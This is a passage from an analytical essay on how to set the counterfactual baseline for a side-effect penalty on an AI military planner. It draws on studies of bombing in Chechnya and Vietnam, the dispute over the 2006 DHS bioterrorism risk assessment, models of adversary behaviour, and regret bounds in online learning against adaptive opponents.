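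However, if a side-effect penalty counts civilian deaths, even a real fall in insurgent attacks would probably offset only a small part of the harm from the strikes. The strikes killed at least 265 people and wounded 368. Lyall estimates that the 81 missing attacks would have killed about 71 Russian soldiers and allied militiamen. Only about 5% of insurgent attacks in Chechnya directly targeted civilians, so perhaps four of the 81 would have done so, although others might have killed bystanders.

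### Bombing in Vietnam

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, found a reaction in the opposite direction. They used American military records for more than 10,000 South Vietnamese hamlets in the second half of 1969. The records scored each hamlet from 1 (full government control) to 5 (full control by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents), based on detailed questionnaires answered by American officers. Kocher and colleagues counted a hamlet as bombed if at least one air sortie struck within two kilometres of its centre.

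American aircraft bombed hamlets under full insurgent control about ten times as often as those under full government control, so simply comparing bombed hamlets with the rest would confuse the effects of bombing with its causes. Kocher and colleagues first compared hamlets that had the same control score in July. Among those under full insurgent control, 74% of the hamlets bombed in September were still under full insurgent control in December, compared with 51% of those not bombed. Among those under moderate insurgent control, 39% of the bombed hamlets and 50% of the others had become contested or moved to government control by December.

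But the bombed hamlets might have been in areas the government was already losing, so Kocher and colleagues matched bombed and unbombed hamlets on population, development, terrain, distance from the border, and earlier control of both the hamlet and its district. In the matched data, bombing made a hamlet under full insurgent control about 13 percentage points more likely to stay that way.

They also used instrumental variables, predicting bombing from each hamlet's control scores in July and August and using only that predicted part to estimate the effect on control in December. This works only if those earlier scores affect December's score through the bombing alone, once September's score is taken into account. The results again suggest that bombing shifted hamlets towards insurgent control, but the estimated size of the effect isn't believable. One model estimates that bombing raised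 a hamlet's score by 9.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

Dell and Querubin later reached a similar conclusion from a cleaner comparison. An algorithm that the United States used to target air strikes rounded its scores, so two almost identical hamlets could fall on either side of a threshold and face different amounts of bombing. The bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government.

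### Why the wars differ

The results may differ because Lyall counted attacks while Kocher and colleagues measured control. As Kocher and colleagues point out, insurgents who fully control a village have little need to attack anyone there, so fewer attacks could mean that the insurgents are winning. If Dell and Querubin are right, this can't be the whole explanation, because they found more insurgent military activity in Vietnam as well as more political activity.

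The insurgents also differed. Chechen groups were small and mostly organised by village, so angry neighbours could press them to stop. The Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and outside support, and a single hamlet could do little to restrain them. Kocher and colleagues suggest this as one reason the results differed, and Lyall's theory also predicts that groups that depend heavily on local people will respond more to them. This seems plausible, but two wars are too few to test it.

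A designer therefore can't be sure of even the direction of the correction. Compared with assuming a fixed enemy, allowing for adaptation makes striking look better if strikes suppress the enemy and worse if they strengthen it.

The size of the reaction matters too. Suppose that in the invented war the enemy is sure to raid if the planner holds, and 6,000 people die. Let a strike persuade the enemy to dig in instead of raiding with probability q. Expected deaths under Strike, in hundreds, are then

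70(1 − q) + 40q = 70 − 30q

Strike saves lives only if q is greater than 1/3. If we borrow Lyall's 24% as a rough value for q, the enemy's reaction helps the planner, but about 6,280 people still die under Strike, 280 more than under Hold. Lyall measured attacks per village, so his figure serves only as an example of a moderate reaction. An evaluator who held the enemy fixed would have correctly judged Strike worse than Hold, but would have overestimated the extra deaths at 1,000.

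### A reaction to a strike is not a reaction to a policy

Using the Chechen results as a reaction function has a further problem. The shelled villages and the villages Lyall compared them with were all within range of the same guns, so insurgents in both sets of villages could adjust to the Russian policy of random fire. If the policy made insurgents throughout the area more cautious, or more determined, the effect would appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out.

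The remaining difference is the effect of being hit while the policy is in place. This is close to a kept strategy, and it doesn't show which rule the insurgents would have adopted if the Russians had never used harassment fire. Kocher and colleagues' comparison of bombed and unbombed hamlets and Dell and Querubin's comparison around the rounding thresholds have the same limitation.

The metal detectors come closer to a test of policy because they were public and permanent, so attackers could plan around them. But the policy applied to everyone, which left no comparison group, so Enders and Sandler had to rely on the years before 1973. Researchers can often get a good comparison group or a real change of policy, but it is hard to get both.

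Dell and Querubin partly address this problem by also comparing places on either side of a boundary between two military regions, where American forces followed different strategies. One strategy emphasised overwhelming firepower and the other put more effort into winning over the population. The firepower strategy "plausibly increased insurgent attacks" and worsened attitudes towards the United States and the South Vietnamese government. This comparison is much closer to what a designer needs, since the two sides of the boundary differed in policy. "Plausibly" seems the right word, because the comparison rests on a single boundary and insurgents could presumably cross it.

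### From past enemies to a new planner

At best, these studies show how particular enemies reacted, on average, to a particular policy over a limited time. Lyall warns against extending his 90-day results to the outcome of a whole war. He also notes that the Russians never seriously tried to win over the population, so his results can't show how shelling compares with that alternative. CrimeSolutions similarly warns about the airport results, since most of the data on metal detectors ends in 1988.

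An average can also hide the reaction that matters most. If half the villages under fire give up and the other half take up arms, the average effect on resistance may be close to zero, and a planner that relies on it will be wrong about every village.

A new kind of planner makes the problem worse. The Chechen insurgents had years of experience with the Russian army, and their reactions reflected what they believed about it. An enemy facing an AI planner would have to judge whether it carries out its threats, abandons long campaigns or can be bluffed. Leeper and Zha's test allows a designer to reuse data on past reactions when a change is too small to alter such beliefs, but replacing the strategist the enemy faces is a large change. The designer will have no record of the enemy's reactions to the new planner until the enemy has had time to respond to it.

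Some reactions leave little trace even then. Lyall notes that deterrence research suffers from severe selection effects when scholars observe only the cases where deterrence failed. In the invented war, a planner that deters the enemy leaves the same record as one that holds against an enemy that never intended to raid.

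## Which model of the enemy should define what would otherwise have happened?

A designer can't tell from a quiet front whether deterrence worked, so they have to combine the record with a model of the enemy to get a baseline. Suppose the reference policy in the invented war is Hold. The next table gives the deaths, in hundreds, that six enemy models predict, and what a designer has to know to use each model.

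| Enemy model | What the designer has to know | Deaths under Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from a quiet period | What the enemy did before | 10 |
| Best response | The enemy's options, aims and knowledge | 60 |
| Worst case | The enemy's options | 200 |
| Equilibrium | Both sides' aims, and what each knows of the other's | 60, if the planner is certain to hold |
| Error-prone enemy | The enemy's aims, and how it errs | 36 |
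| Mixture of enemy types | How probable each type is | 54.5 |

The last two figures depend on particular assumptions about errors and probabilities. Strike results in 4,000 deaths, which is 3,000 more than under the forecast, but 2,000 fewer than under the best response and 16,000 fewer than under the worst case.

### Forecasting from past conduct

Suppose the planner's side has held and the enemy has waited for a year. A forecaster who expects both to continue predicts 1,000 deaths without needing to know what the enemy wants. The forecast is sound if the enemy's reasons for waiting would also apply in the baseline. But if the enemy waited because it expected retaliation, it will raid once it learns that the planner would hold whatever happened.

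More data doesn't always solve this problem. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an invented record of two kinds of attack and how many succeeded.

| Attackers | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

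A defender who sees only the top row will strengthen the defences against type A. The attackers then switch to type B, which succeeds about twice as often for both elite and ordinary attackers. The totals don't show this because the elite attackers had nearly always chosen type A. A war planner could draw the same kind of wrong conclusion from its records if the enemy had sent its worst troops on every raid so far.

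### The dispute over the 2006 bioterrorism assessment

American risk analysts argued for several years about whether to forecast an enemy like this at all. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 pathogens by risk. According to Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, it used an event tree, a branching diagram that runs from the decision to attack through to the consequences. Experts assigned a probability to each branch, including the terrorists' choice of target and pathogen, much as they would for an earthquake or a reactor failure. The risk was then

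risk = Σ p(s) × C(s)

where s is one path through the tree, p(s) is the product of the probabilities along it, and C(s) is the harm at the end. Engineers developed the method for accidents at nuclear power plants. Slides that DHS later released show its contractor, Battelle, telling reviewers that the translation to bioterrorism was "in general straightforward".

At the department's request, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment. In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008), the committee objected mainly that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions as random events. The probability of an attack did not depend on how much damage it would do, although terrorists choose their attacks for the damage. If a new vaccine halved the deaths from anthrax, an event tree with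 unchanged probabilities would halve the risk from anthrax and leave the risk from every other pathogen the same. But a terrorist group might switch pathogens, as hijackers seem to have switched methods after 1973. The committee's draft said that the probability of an enemy's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". The committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

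Parnell and his co-authors, all members of the committee, illustrated the objection with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts using an event tree would have assigned small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to aircraft as a weapon. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. The example is weaker than it seems, because any attack described in enough detail is improbable, and an event tree adds up a great many of them. The committee's stronger point is that the probabilities stay the same when the defences change.

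DHS commissioned a defence from two analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt. They polled seven experts on risk and decision analysis, and five agreed that event trees and related methods are useful for terrorism. The other two had reservations about using such methods alone, but wanted to supplement them rather than replace them. The poll is weak evidence about the 2006 assessment itself, because the experts were answering about the methods in general and did not necessarily know the assessment.

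In their technical note, Ezell and von Winterfeldt concede that terrorists adapt and that attack probabilities are by far the hardest part to estimate. They propose estimating the probabilities given the current defences, then re-estimating them whenever the defences change. Comparisons also help, since experts may be unable to say how likely a radiological attack is but can still judge it more likely than a nuclear one. They see no fundamental difference between estimating the probability of an attack and estimating that of a natural disaster.

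With that concession, the two sides were closer than their language suggests, because both accepted that a change in defences changes what terrorists do. They disagreed about whether experts should estimate the new probabilities by judgement or a model should derive them from the terrorists' aims. Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods for Counterterrorism*, describe the choice similarly, as one between treating what the terrorist does as an uncertainty for the defender and treating it as a decision by the attacker.

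Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, argued the committee's side using a "defender-attacker-defender" model. The defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and chooses an attack, and the defender responds. In Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* (2009), Parnell claims that treating the attacker's decisions as chance events, as the older method does, can change which risks rank highest and may understate the danger. Parnell, Smith and Moxley demonstrated their model on notional data, so the results show that the two methods can disagree, but not how often or which better predicts real attacks. They also kept a role for the older method in assessing attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerability and the resulting harm.

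Ezell, von Winterfeldt and three colleagues published their case in *Risk Analysis* in 2010. Brown, who had served on the committee, and Cox replied the following year. Brown and Cox's simplest examples concern an attacker who can read the defender's assessment. If the defender ranks five attacks from most to least likely, the attacker may avoid the top two because the defender is ready for them and the bottom two because they would probably fail. The middle attack then becomes the most likely. Another attacker, unsure what will work, may choose whichever attack the assessment ranks as most likely to succeed. Brown and Cox point out that a random ranking would then have been just as accurate.

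DHS could avoid both problems by keeping its assessment secret, but another of their examples doesn't depend on a leak. An attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Without protection, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker should choose B on these odds, so the defender expects to save 540,000 lives by protecting heavily against B and 480,000 by protecting lightly against both.

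Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work. Six times in ten it will, and the attacker goes ahead. Otherwise the attacker turns to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Guarding against B alone still saves 540,000 lives on average, but splitting the protection now saves

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The defender's estimates of success were correct but still led to the wrong decision. The probability of plan A is 0, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on what the attacker can learn. Brown and Cox advise the defender to keep the whole range of probabilities and choose the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across that range.

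A good expert would allow for the attacker's research when estimating the probabilities, as Ezell and von Winterfeldt could reply, but an event tree doesn't prompt anyone to do so. For a war baseline, this part of the argument favours the committee, because the baseline describes a policy the planner is not following, and past frequencies are least informative about such a policy.

But the committee's alternative also depends on judgement. Brown and Cox cite Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting to support the claim that experts are slightly worse than random guessing at predicting the acts of foreign leaders and combatants. If so, that is a problem for decision models too, because someone still has to judge what the terrorists want.

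### Best responses and worst cases

The committee proposed three replacements for the event tree. In each, the analyst enters the terrorists' aims and limits, and the calculation returns the attack that serves those aims best. One keeps the tree but turns each of the terrorists' choices into a decision that maximises expected damage. Another, which Brown, Carlyle and Wood set out in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security*, an appendix to the council's report, has three stages:

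min over d, max over a, min over m of loss(d, a, m)

The defender chooses investments d to keep the loss low. The attacker sees them and chooses the attack a that does the most damage. The defender then limits the damage with the measures m that the investments made available. To get a war baseline from a model like this, a designer would fix the planner's policy at Hold and see what the enemy chooses.

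With the payoffs in the invented war, the enemy's best response is Raid, and the baseline is 6,000 deaths. The designer has to know the enemy's aims fairly precisely to get this answer, because a small difference in what the enemy values can change its best response from one action to another. If the enemy actually values waiting slightly more than raiding, the baseline falls to 1,000 deaths.

Because the attacker's aims are uncertain, the committee assumed that the attacker wants to maximise whatever the defender wants to minimise. It cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual in support, and noted that if terrorists want something else, the defender will do better than the model predicts. Another appendix to the National Academies report, on game theory, cautions that a model of directly opposed aims is "at best an approximation" for terrorism.

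The approximation would be bad in the invented war, because scorching the city is this enemy's least preferred option. An enemy that wanted to maximise civilian deaths would scorch the city, so the best response would become the worst case, with 20,000 deaths.

The National Research Council accepted that its three-stage model is very conservative and said that good management requires this. That's reasonable for someone buying vaccines, because overestimating an attacker leads to too much protection. But in a side-effect penalty, overestimating the enemy lets harm go unpenalized. If the planner is penalized only for deaths above a baseline of 20,000, none of its three policies incurs a penalty. Applying the worst case to the planner's actual policy as well doesn't help, because the enemy can scorch the city under Hold, Strike or Deter. All three then lead to 20,000 deaths, so the comparison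 can't distinguish them.

Brown, Carlyle and Wood call their model prescriptive, meaning that it recommends prudent investments, and contrast it with the descriptive model in the 2006 assessment. A baseline has to be descriptive, because making it more pessimistic for the sake of safety makes it less accurate and reduces the penalty.

Under US military doctrine, intelligence staffs describe both the enemy's most likely course of action and its most dangerous one, so that a commander can plan around what the enemy will probably do and still prepare for something worse. In the invented war, Scorch is clearly the most dangerous course. An officer who relies on the quiet year would choose Wait as the most likely course, while one who relies on the enemy's aims would choose Raid. A designer can likewise take the baseline from the most likely course and separately test whether the plan could survive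 the most dangerous one. Averaging the two would make no sense unless the designer knew how probable each was.

### The circle in an equilibrium baseline

An equilibrium holds the planner and the enemy to the same standard, so it can seem a fairer baseline than the enemy's best response, but calculating one normally means assuming that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, consider this unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides try to conceal them. A more elaborate version lets each side have private information, but it still assumes that both assign the same probabilities to what that information might be.

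With a side-effect penalty, there is also a circle. The equilibrium depends on the planner's score, the score includes the penalty, and the penalty depends on the baseline, which is the number of deaths in the equilibrium. Let D(b) be the deaths in equilibrium when the designer sets the baseline at b. A consistent baseline is one for which

b = D(b)

Suppose that in the invented war, striking is worth 20 points to the planner if the enemy raids or entrenches and 10 if it waits. Holding is always worth 0. Deter leads to a strike if the enemy raids, so it is worth 20 in that case and 0 otherwise. The planner loses one point for every hundred deaths above the baseline.

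Suppose b = 10. If the enemy waits, striking gains 10 points but loses 15 for causing 2,500 deaths, so the planner does better with Deter. Waiting is the enemy's best response to Deter, so the result is 1,000 deaths, which matches the baseline.

If b = 40 and the enemy entrenches, striking gains 20 points and incurs no penalty, because the 4,000 deaths don't exceed the baseline. The planner therefore strikes, and the enemy's best response is to entrench, which results in 4,000 deaths and again matches the baseline. A baseline of 15 is also consistent if the planner strikes at random one time in three and otherwise follows Deter. The designer has no reason within the game to prefer any of these baselines to the others.

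The higher figure illustrates a general problem, which is that any equilibrium in which the planner faces no penalty and both sides follow definite policies provides a consistent baseline. If the baseline is set at the number of deaths in that equilibrium, the planner incurs no penalty for its policy and would earn no bonus for switching to another, so it has no reason to change. In the invented war, that equilibrium is Strike against an entrenched enemy.

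The circularity is harmless if the penalty is simply the difference between deaths and the baseline, because the designer can then find the equilibrium without knowing b. In that equilibrium, with the gains above, the enemy waits and 1,000 people die.

A consistent baseline always exists if both sides can randomise among a finite number of policies and the penalty changes gradually with b. This can be shown by extending Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium, adding an imaginary third player whose only aim is to set b equal to the expected number of deaths.

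A sharp cut-off for approving plans can leave no solution. Suppose the planner announces its policy, the enemy makes its best response, and a military authority approves only plans that kill fewer people than the baseline. The planner then picks the approved plan with the greatest military gain, or holds if no plan qualifies.

| Baseline | Approved plans | Planner's choice | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
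| 60 | Strike, Deter | Strike | 40 |
| 40 | Deter | Deter | 10 |
| 10 | None | Hold | 60 |

No baseline equals the death toll it leads to. Any baseline above 40 leads to 40 deaths, any baseline above 10 and up to 40 leads to 10, and any baseline of 10 or lower leads to 60. If each death toll is used as the next baseline, the tolls cycle through 40, 10 and 60 indefinitely. This happens even though the authority's rule, that a plan must kill fewer people than would have died without it, sounds reasonable.

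A designer can remove the circularity by fixing the planner's baseline policy at Hold. Then only the enemy has a choice, and the equilibrium is its best response to Hold, which results in 6,000 deaths.

### An enemy that makes mistakes

Real commanders misjudge things, so a designer may want an enemy that usually does what serves it best but sometimes doesn't. Rios and Rios Insua describe a proposal by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema, who estimate how much the attacker would value each option and make its probability proportional to that value:

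p(option) = value of option / sum of all values

Under Hold, waiting is worth 3 to the invented enemy, raiding 5 and entrenching 2. Scorching has a negative value, so we have to leave it out. The enemy then waits with probability 0.3, raids with probability 0.5 and entrenches with probability 0.2, and the baseline is

0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.2 × 15 = 36

Rios and Rios Insua object that an attacker who maximises expected value would certainly choose the best option. That is a good objection if the designer believes the attacker is rational, but it doesn't apply if the designer is trying to describe mistakes. A more serious difficulty is that the baseline depends on where the value scale starts. Adding 5 to every value changes the baseline from 36 to 31.4, even though the enemy's preferences stay the same.

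Game theorists often use the logit rule instead, which makes the probability of each option proportional to e^(λ × value). Adding a constant to every value doesn't change these probabilities. The number λ measures how reliably the enemy picks its better options. At λ = 0 the enemy chooses at random, and as λ grows its behavior approaches a best response.

| λ | Deaths under Hold, in hundreds |
|---|---|
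| 0 | 71.3 |
| 0.5 | 42.8 |
| 1 | 52.4 |
| Very large | 60 |

As the enemy becomes more careless, the baseline falls and then rises again, because a moderately careless enemy misses some chances to raid, while one that acts completely at random burns the city a quarter of the time. A designer who knows only that the enemy makes mistakes can't tell whether to move the baseline up or down from 60. The designer has to estimate λ from evidence about this enemy, and the rule still assumes that the enemy makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

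Red teaming, in which people play the enemy, may reveal mistakes that no formula would produce. The National Research Council says that such exercises can show how limited intelligence, unusual thinking and group dynamics shape an attack. It recommends them as a fairly inexpensive way for decision-makers to find what they have overlooked about an opponent, but warns that they don't directly settle how to divide money between defences. They probably won't settle a baseline either, because a few games can reveal an option missing from the analysis, but estimating how often an enemy would choose it takes many repetitions.

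### A mixture of enemy types

The remaining approach lets the designer consider many possible enemies instead of settling on one. Rios and Rios Insua call their version adversarial risk analysis. The defender assigns probabilities to what the attacker might want and believe, draws one set of aims and beliefs at random, and works out the best attack for an attacker who holds them. After thousands of draws, the defender estimates each attack's probability as the share of draws in which it was the best choice. The probability of attack is therefore an output of the analysis, as the committee wanted, but the defender's uncertainty about the attacker's aims is an input.

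Their example concerns whether to put undercover marshals on flights. The defender thinks there is an 80% chance of facing one class of terrorist and a 20% chance of facing another. In 10,000 simulated draws, the first class tried to hijack an aircraft 84% of the time and the second 39%. Together these give

0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75

With an estimated 75% probability of an attempted hijacking, marshals have an expected value of 74.0 to the defender, compared with 45.9 for doing without them. On the defender's figures, marshals are the better choice whenever that probability exceeds about 31%, so the estimate could be much too high without changing the decision. Errors matter more when a planner is penalized only for harm above a baseline, because the size of the penalty then depends directly on the baseline estimate.

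The method is harder to apply when both sides choose at the same time, because the attacker's best move depends on what he expects the defender to do. To model that expectation, the defender has to consider how the attacker thinks about her decision, which depends on how he thinks she thinks about his, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua stop at the level where the defender runs out of information, and assume a probability distribution there that favours no option. They then check whether changing that assumption changes the recommendation. If it does, the defender needs to find out more before relying on the recommendation.

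For the invented war, suppose three types of enemy are possible:

- A raider, with a probability of 70%, has the payoffs used so far.
- A garrison, with a probability of 25%, wants only to keep its positions. It waits unless the planner strikes, and then it entrenches.
- An avenger, with a probability of 5%, scorches the city whatever the planner does.

The baseline for Hold, in hundreds of deaths, is

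0.70 × 60 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.05 × 200 = 54.5

The avenger contributes 10 of these 54.5, although it is the least probable type and probably the one the designer knows least about. This matters if the designer compares the baseline with what actually happened. Suppose the planner strikes, the enemy entrenches, and 4,000 people die. Against the original baseline, Strike seems to have saved 1,450 lives. But an avenger would have burned the city, so the designer now knows that the enemy isn't one. Ruling out that type raises the chance of a raider to 70/95, or about 74%, and lowers the baseline to 46.8, so Strike saves about 680 lives.

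Of the six models, a mixture seems the best baseline, provided the designer revises it in this way. It can include a best response, a habit of waiting or a tendency to make mistakes as types, and it weights the worst case by its probability. The probabilities themselves must come from elsewhere. Once the avenger is ruled out, let r be the probability that the enemy is a raider. Expected deaths under Hold are then 60r + 10(1 − r), which exceeds the 40 under Strike only if r is above 0.6. Watching the enemy dig in under fire doesn't help to estimate r, since the raider and the garrison both do that.

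## Can the enemy's reaction be learned from experience?

To use a mixture of enemy types, a planner needs a probability for each type, and it might hope to learn these by trying out its policies and watching what the enemy does. Online learning, a branch of machine learning, studies players who learn this way. In each of many rounds, the player chooses an action, suffers a loss and adjusts. In a "bandit" problem, the player sees only the loss from the action it took. A war planner is in the same position, because a month of striking shows the death toll under Strike but not what it would have been under Hold.

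### Two ways to count regret

Researchers usually judge a learner by its regret, which is how much more it lost than it would have lost by repeating the best single action throughout. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that the standard definition loses much of its meaning when the opponent reacts. They write the loss in round t as fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ), because it may depend on everything the player has done so far. If the player's real actions were X₁ to X_T, then

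external regret = Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)

policy regret = Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

with expected values if the player randomises. External regret, the standard measure, changes one round's action at a time and leaves the opponent responding to the real past. It amounts to the cancelled strike, which the enemy had no time to notice, repeated every night. Policy regret changes the whole history, so the opponent responds to the alternative.

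Suppose the invented war lasts ten rounds. The enemy waits in the first round, learns the planner's policy at the end of each round, and makes its best response in the next. The planner holds in every round, so the enemy raids nine times. The table shows total deaths, in hundreds, for each policy the planner could have followed throughout.

| Policy in all ten rounds | Against the enemy's recorded moves | Against the moves it would have made |
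|---|---|---|
| Hold | 550 | 550 |
| Strike | 655 | 385 |
| Deter | 640 | 100 |

Against the enemy's recorded moves, no other choice does better than Hold, so the planner's external regret is zero. Its policy regret is 450, or 45,000 deaths, because an enemy that knew about the standing order to strike back would have waited every time.

A planner that learns by reducing external regret can end up in this position, just as nightly comparisons that treated the enemy's behavior as fixed led it from striking to holding. It then stays there because, once the enemy is raiding, Hold looks like the best reply.

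Arora and his co-authors add that a learner can lower its external regret by making the alternatives look worse. If an enemy scorched the city whenever the planner had struck in the previous round, a planner that always struck would have almost no external regret, because 20,000 people would die each round whatever it did in that round.

### One move that settles everything

A learner is usually said to succeed if its regret is sublinear, so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero over time. Many bandit algorithms achieve this for external regret. Arora and colleagues proved in 2012 that no bandit algorithm can guarantee it for policy regret if the opponent has unlimited memory.

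The proof uses one simple opponent. Any learner plays some action y in the first round with a probability p greater than zero. The opponent sets the first round's loss at 0. From the second round on, the loss is 1 if the learner opened with y and 0 otherwise, whatever it does later. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1). A player that always chose some other action would have had no loss, so the policy regret is at least p(T − 1), which grows in proportion to T. External regret is zero, because no later action makes any difference.

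Randomising the first move helps only a little. With three policies, the planner must choose at least one with a probability of a third or more, and the opponent can be one that punishes that policy. If the worst possible loss in a round is 1, the expected policy regret against that opponent is at least 333 over 1,000 rounds.

A real population might behave rather like this if an opening bombardment provoked resistance that no later restraint could end. The planner would have no information about this reaction when it made its first move, and any it gained afterwards would come too late to help.

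Comparing a learner with someone who knew the right opening in advance seems unfair as a criticism of the learner's skill. But a designer who sets the baseline at "the planner holds from the start" is asking for that same comparison. The proof shows that the war itself can't supply it, because once the planner has opened with a strike, every later observation comes from an enemy that has already been struck.

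Arora and colleagues also consider an opponent that holds no grudge but runs a copy of EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm that picks actions at random and favours those that have done well. If the opponent sets the loss of each action equal to the probability that EXP3 gives it, EXP3 ends up choosing almost evenly among all its actions and keeps losing at a steady rate. If the player had stuck to any one action, its total loss would have grown more slowly than the number of rounds.

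### Enemies that forget

The result changes if the opponent has a limited memory, so that the loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Arora and colleagues modify any bandit algorithm with low external regret so that it switches actions less often. The algorithm picks an action, repeats it for τ rounds, and treats the average loss over those rounds as the result of a single round. After the first m rounds of each batch, the opponent no longer remembers earlier batches, so the learner sees how the opponent responds to a settled policy.

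If the original algorithm has external regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the slowed version has policy regret of at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the original regret, multiplied by τ because each mistake now lasts for a whole batch. The second accounts for the first m rounds of each batch, when the opponent is still reacting to the previous policy, and the third for any incomplete batch at the end. Longer batches raise the first term and lower the second. If R(J) is of order J^q, the best τ is of order T^((1−q)/(2−q)), which gives a policy regret of order T^(1/(2−q)).

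For EXP3, q is 1/2. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, external regret is about 1,000, and policy regret with batches of 100 rounds is about 10,000. Other researchers proved in 2014 that no algorithm can achieve a lower order of policy regret in general.

For three policies, the paper's bound is roughly 2.8(m + 1)T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds and m is how many previous rounds the enemy remembers. Nobody can lose more than T in T rounds, so a bound above T guarantees nothing. The bound falls below T after about 190 rounds if the enemy remembers one previous round, and after about 31,000 if it remembers ten. The planner might learn faster than the bound guarantees, but few wars offer even 190 comparable rounds of anything larger than a patrol or an air sortie.

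People also die while the planner runs these batches. To learn how the enemy responds to a settled policy of holding, the planner has to hold until the enemy settles too, and each round of raids in the invented war kills 6,000 people.

### When the two measures conflict

In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove that a learner can do well on policy regret and still do badly on external regret, even though policy regret looks like the stricter standard. They construct a case in which every way of playing that does well on one measure does badly on the other.

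Their example works like a truce, which the player either keeps or breaks in each round. A player that kept the truce in the previous two rounds earns 1/2 for keeping it again and 1 for breaking it. Otherwise the player earns nothing. Keeping the truce forever earns 1/2 a round, which no other pattern beats in the long run, so there is no policy regret. But external regret grows by 1/2 every round, because breaking the truce in any single round would have earned 1. A player that repeatedly keeps the truce for two rounds and then breaks it has no external regret, but it earns only 1/3 a round on average.

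(The paper's main text describes a simpler version that treats both actions alike, and there the conflict disappears. A player that switches action every two rounds earns an average of 1/2 and has no regret of either kind. The supplement's version, given here, does work.)

Arora and colleagues also found a more encouraging result for opponents who pursue their own interests instead of trying to hurt the learner. If both sides use stable learning rules with low external regret, both also have low policy regret. A rule is stable if changing the other side's last m moves hardly changes what the rule does next. EXP3 is one such rule.

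This result is less useful for a war baseline than it seems, because the theorem's alternative history differs from the real one only in the last m rounds. Suppose an enemy judges the planner on its whole record, and the planner has held for 500 rounds. Changing the last three to Deter would barely affect the enemy's behaviour, so the regret measured by the theorem would be small. But if the planner had deterred from the start, the enemy might never have raided. The theorem also doesn't cover an enemy that reacts sharply to news of a standing order, as the enemy in the invented war does.

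### Terrain, supplies and too many policies

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies Markov games, in which both sides' actions move the situation from one state to another. Unlike in a bandit problem, the situation can include terrain and supplies. Each episode lasts H steps, with S possible states and A actions for the learner, and the opponent chooses its policy for the episode after seeing the learner's. The results depend heavily on the assumptions about the opponent.

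| Assumption about the opponent | Policy regret over T episodes |
|---|---|
| It remembers everything | Grows in proportion to T |
| It doesn't react at all, but switches among L plans in an arbitrary order | At least of order √(T(SA/L)^L) |
| It reacts only to the current policy, by a rule that never changes | At least of order T or the number of policies, whichever is smaller |
| The same, and it is "consistent" | At most of order √T |

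The second row is relevant to enemies that change their aims. With 10 states, 3 actions and 5 plans, (SA/L)^L is 6⁵, or 7,776. Constants aside, the learner needs several thousand episodes before its average regret can become small, even though this opponent does not react to anything the learner does.

The third row comes from a case where the opponent's response earns the learner a reward only if the learner plays one particular policy. The responses to other policies give no clue about which one that is, so the learner has to try them all. With 3 actions, 10 states and 5 steps, there are 3⁵⁰ policies, which is about 7 followed by 23 zeros.

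Seeing the enemy's strategy after every episode doesn't help. If the planner captured the enemy's complete orders after each battle, it could work out how any policy of its own would have fared against those orders, which is all that external regret requires. But policy regret depends on the orders the enemy would have written in response to a different policy, and the captured orders don't include those.

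Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that the opponent is consistent. If two of the learner's policies prescribe the same behaviour in some state at some step, the opponent must behave the same way there under both. The learner then needs to learn only one response for each combination of step, state and action, or 150 responses in the example above. If the opponent is only approximately consistent, the regret gains a term proportional to T and to the size of the inconsistency. The method extends to opponents that remember several episodes, but the learner must then know a limit on their memory, and the guarantee weakens if some situations arise only rarely.

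They call the assumption natural for a self-interested opponent and argue that playing optimally against a known strategy requires it. That seems wrong for an opponent that looks ahead. On a quiet front, Hold and Deter look the same, so a consistent enemy would have to make the same decision about raiding under both. The enemy in the invented war decides differently because of what would happen after a raid. The assumption makes learning feasible, but it also rules out deterrence.

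A designer could avoid this problem by counting the public announcement of a standing order as an action. A quiet front after an announcement would then be a different state from a quiet front without one. But a consistent enemy would still have to react the same way to a sincere announcement and a bluff.

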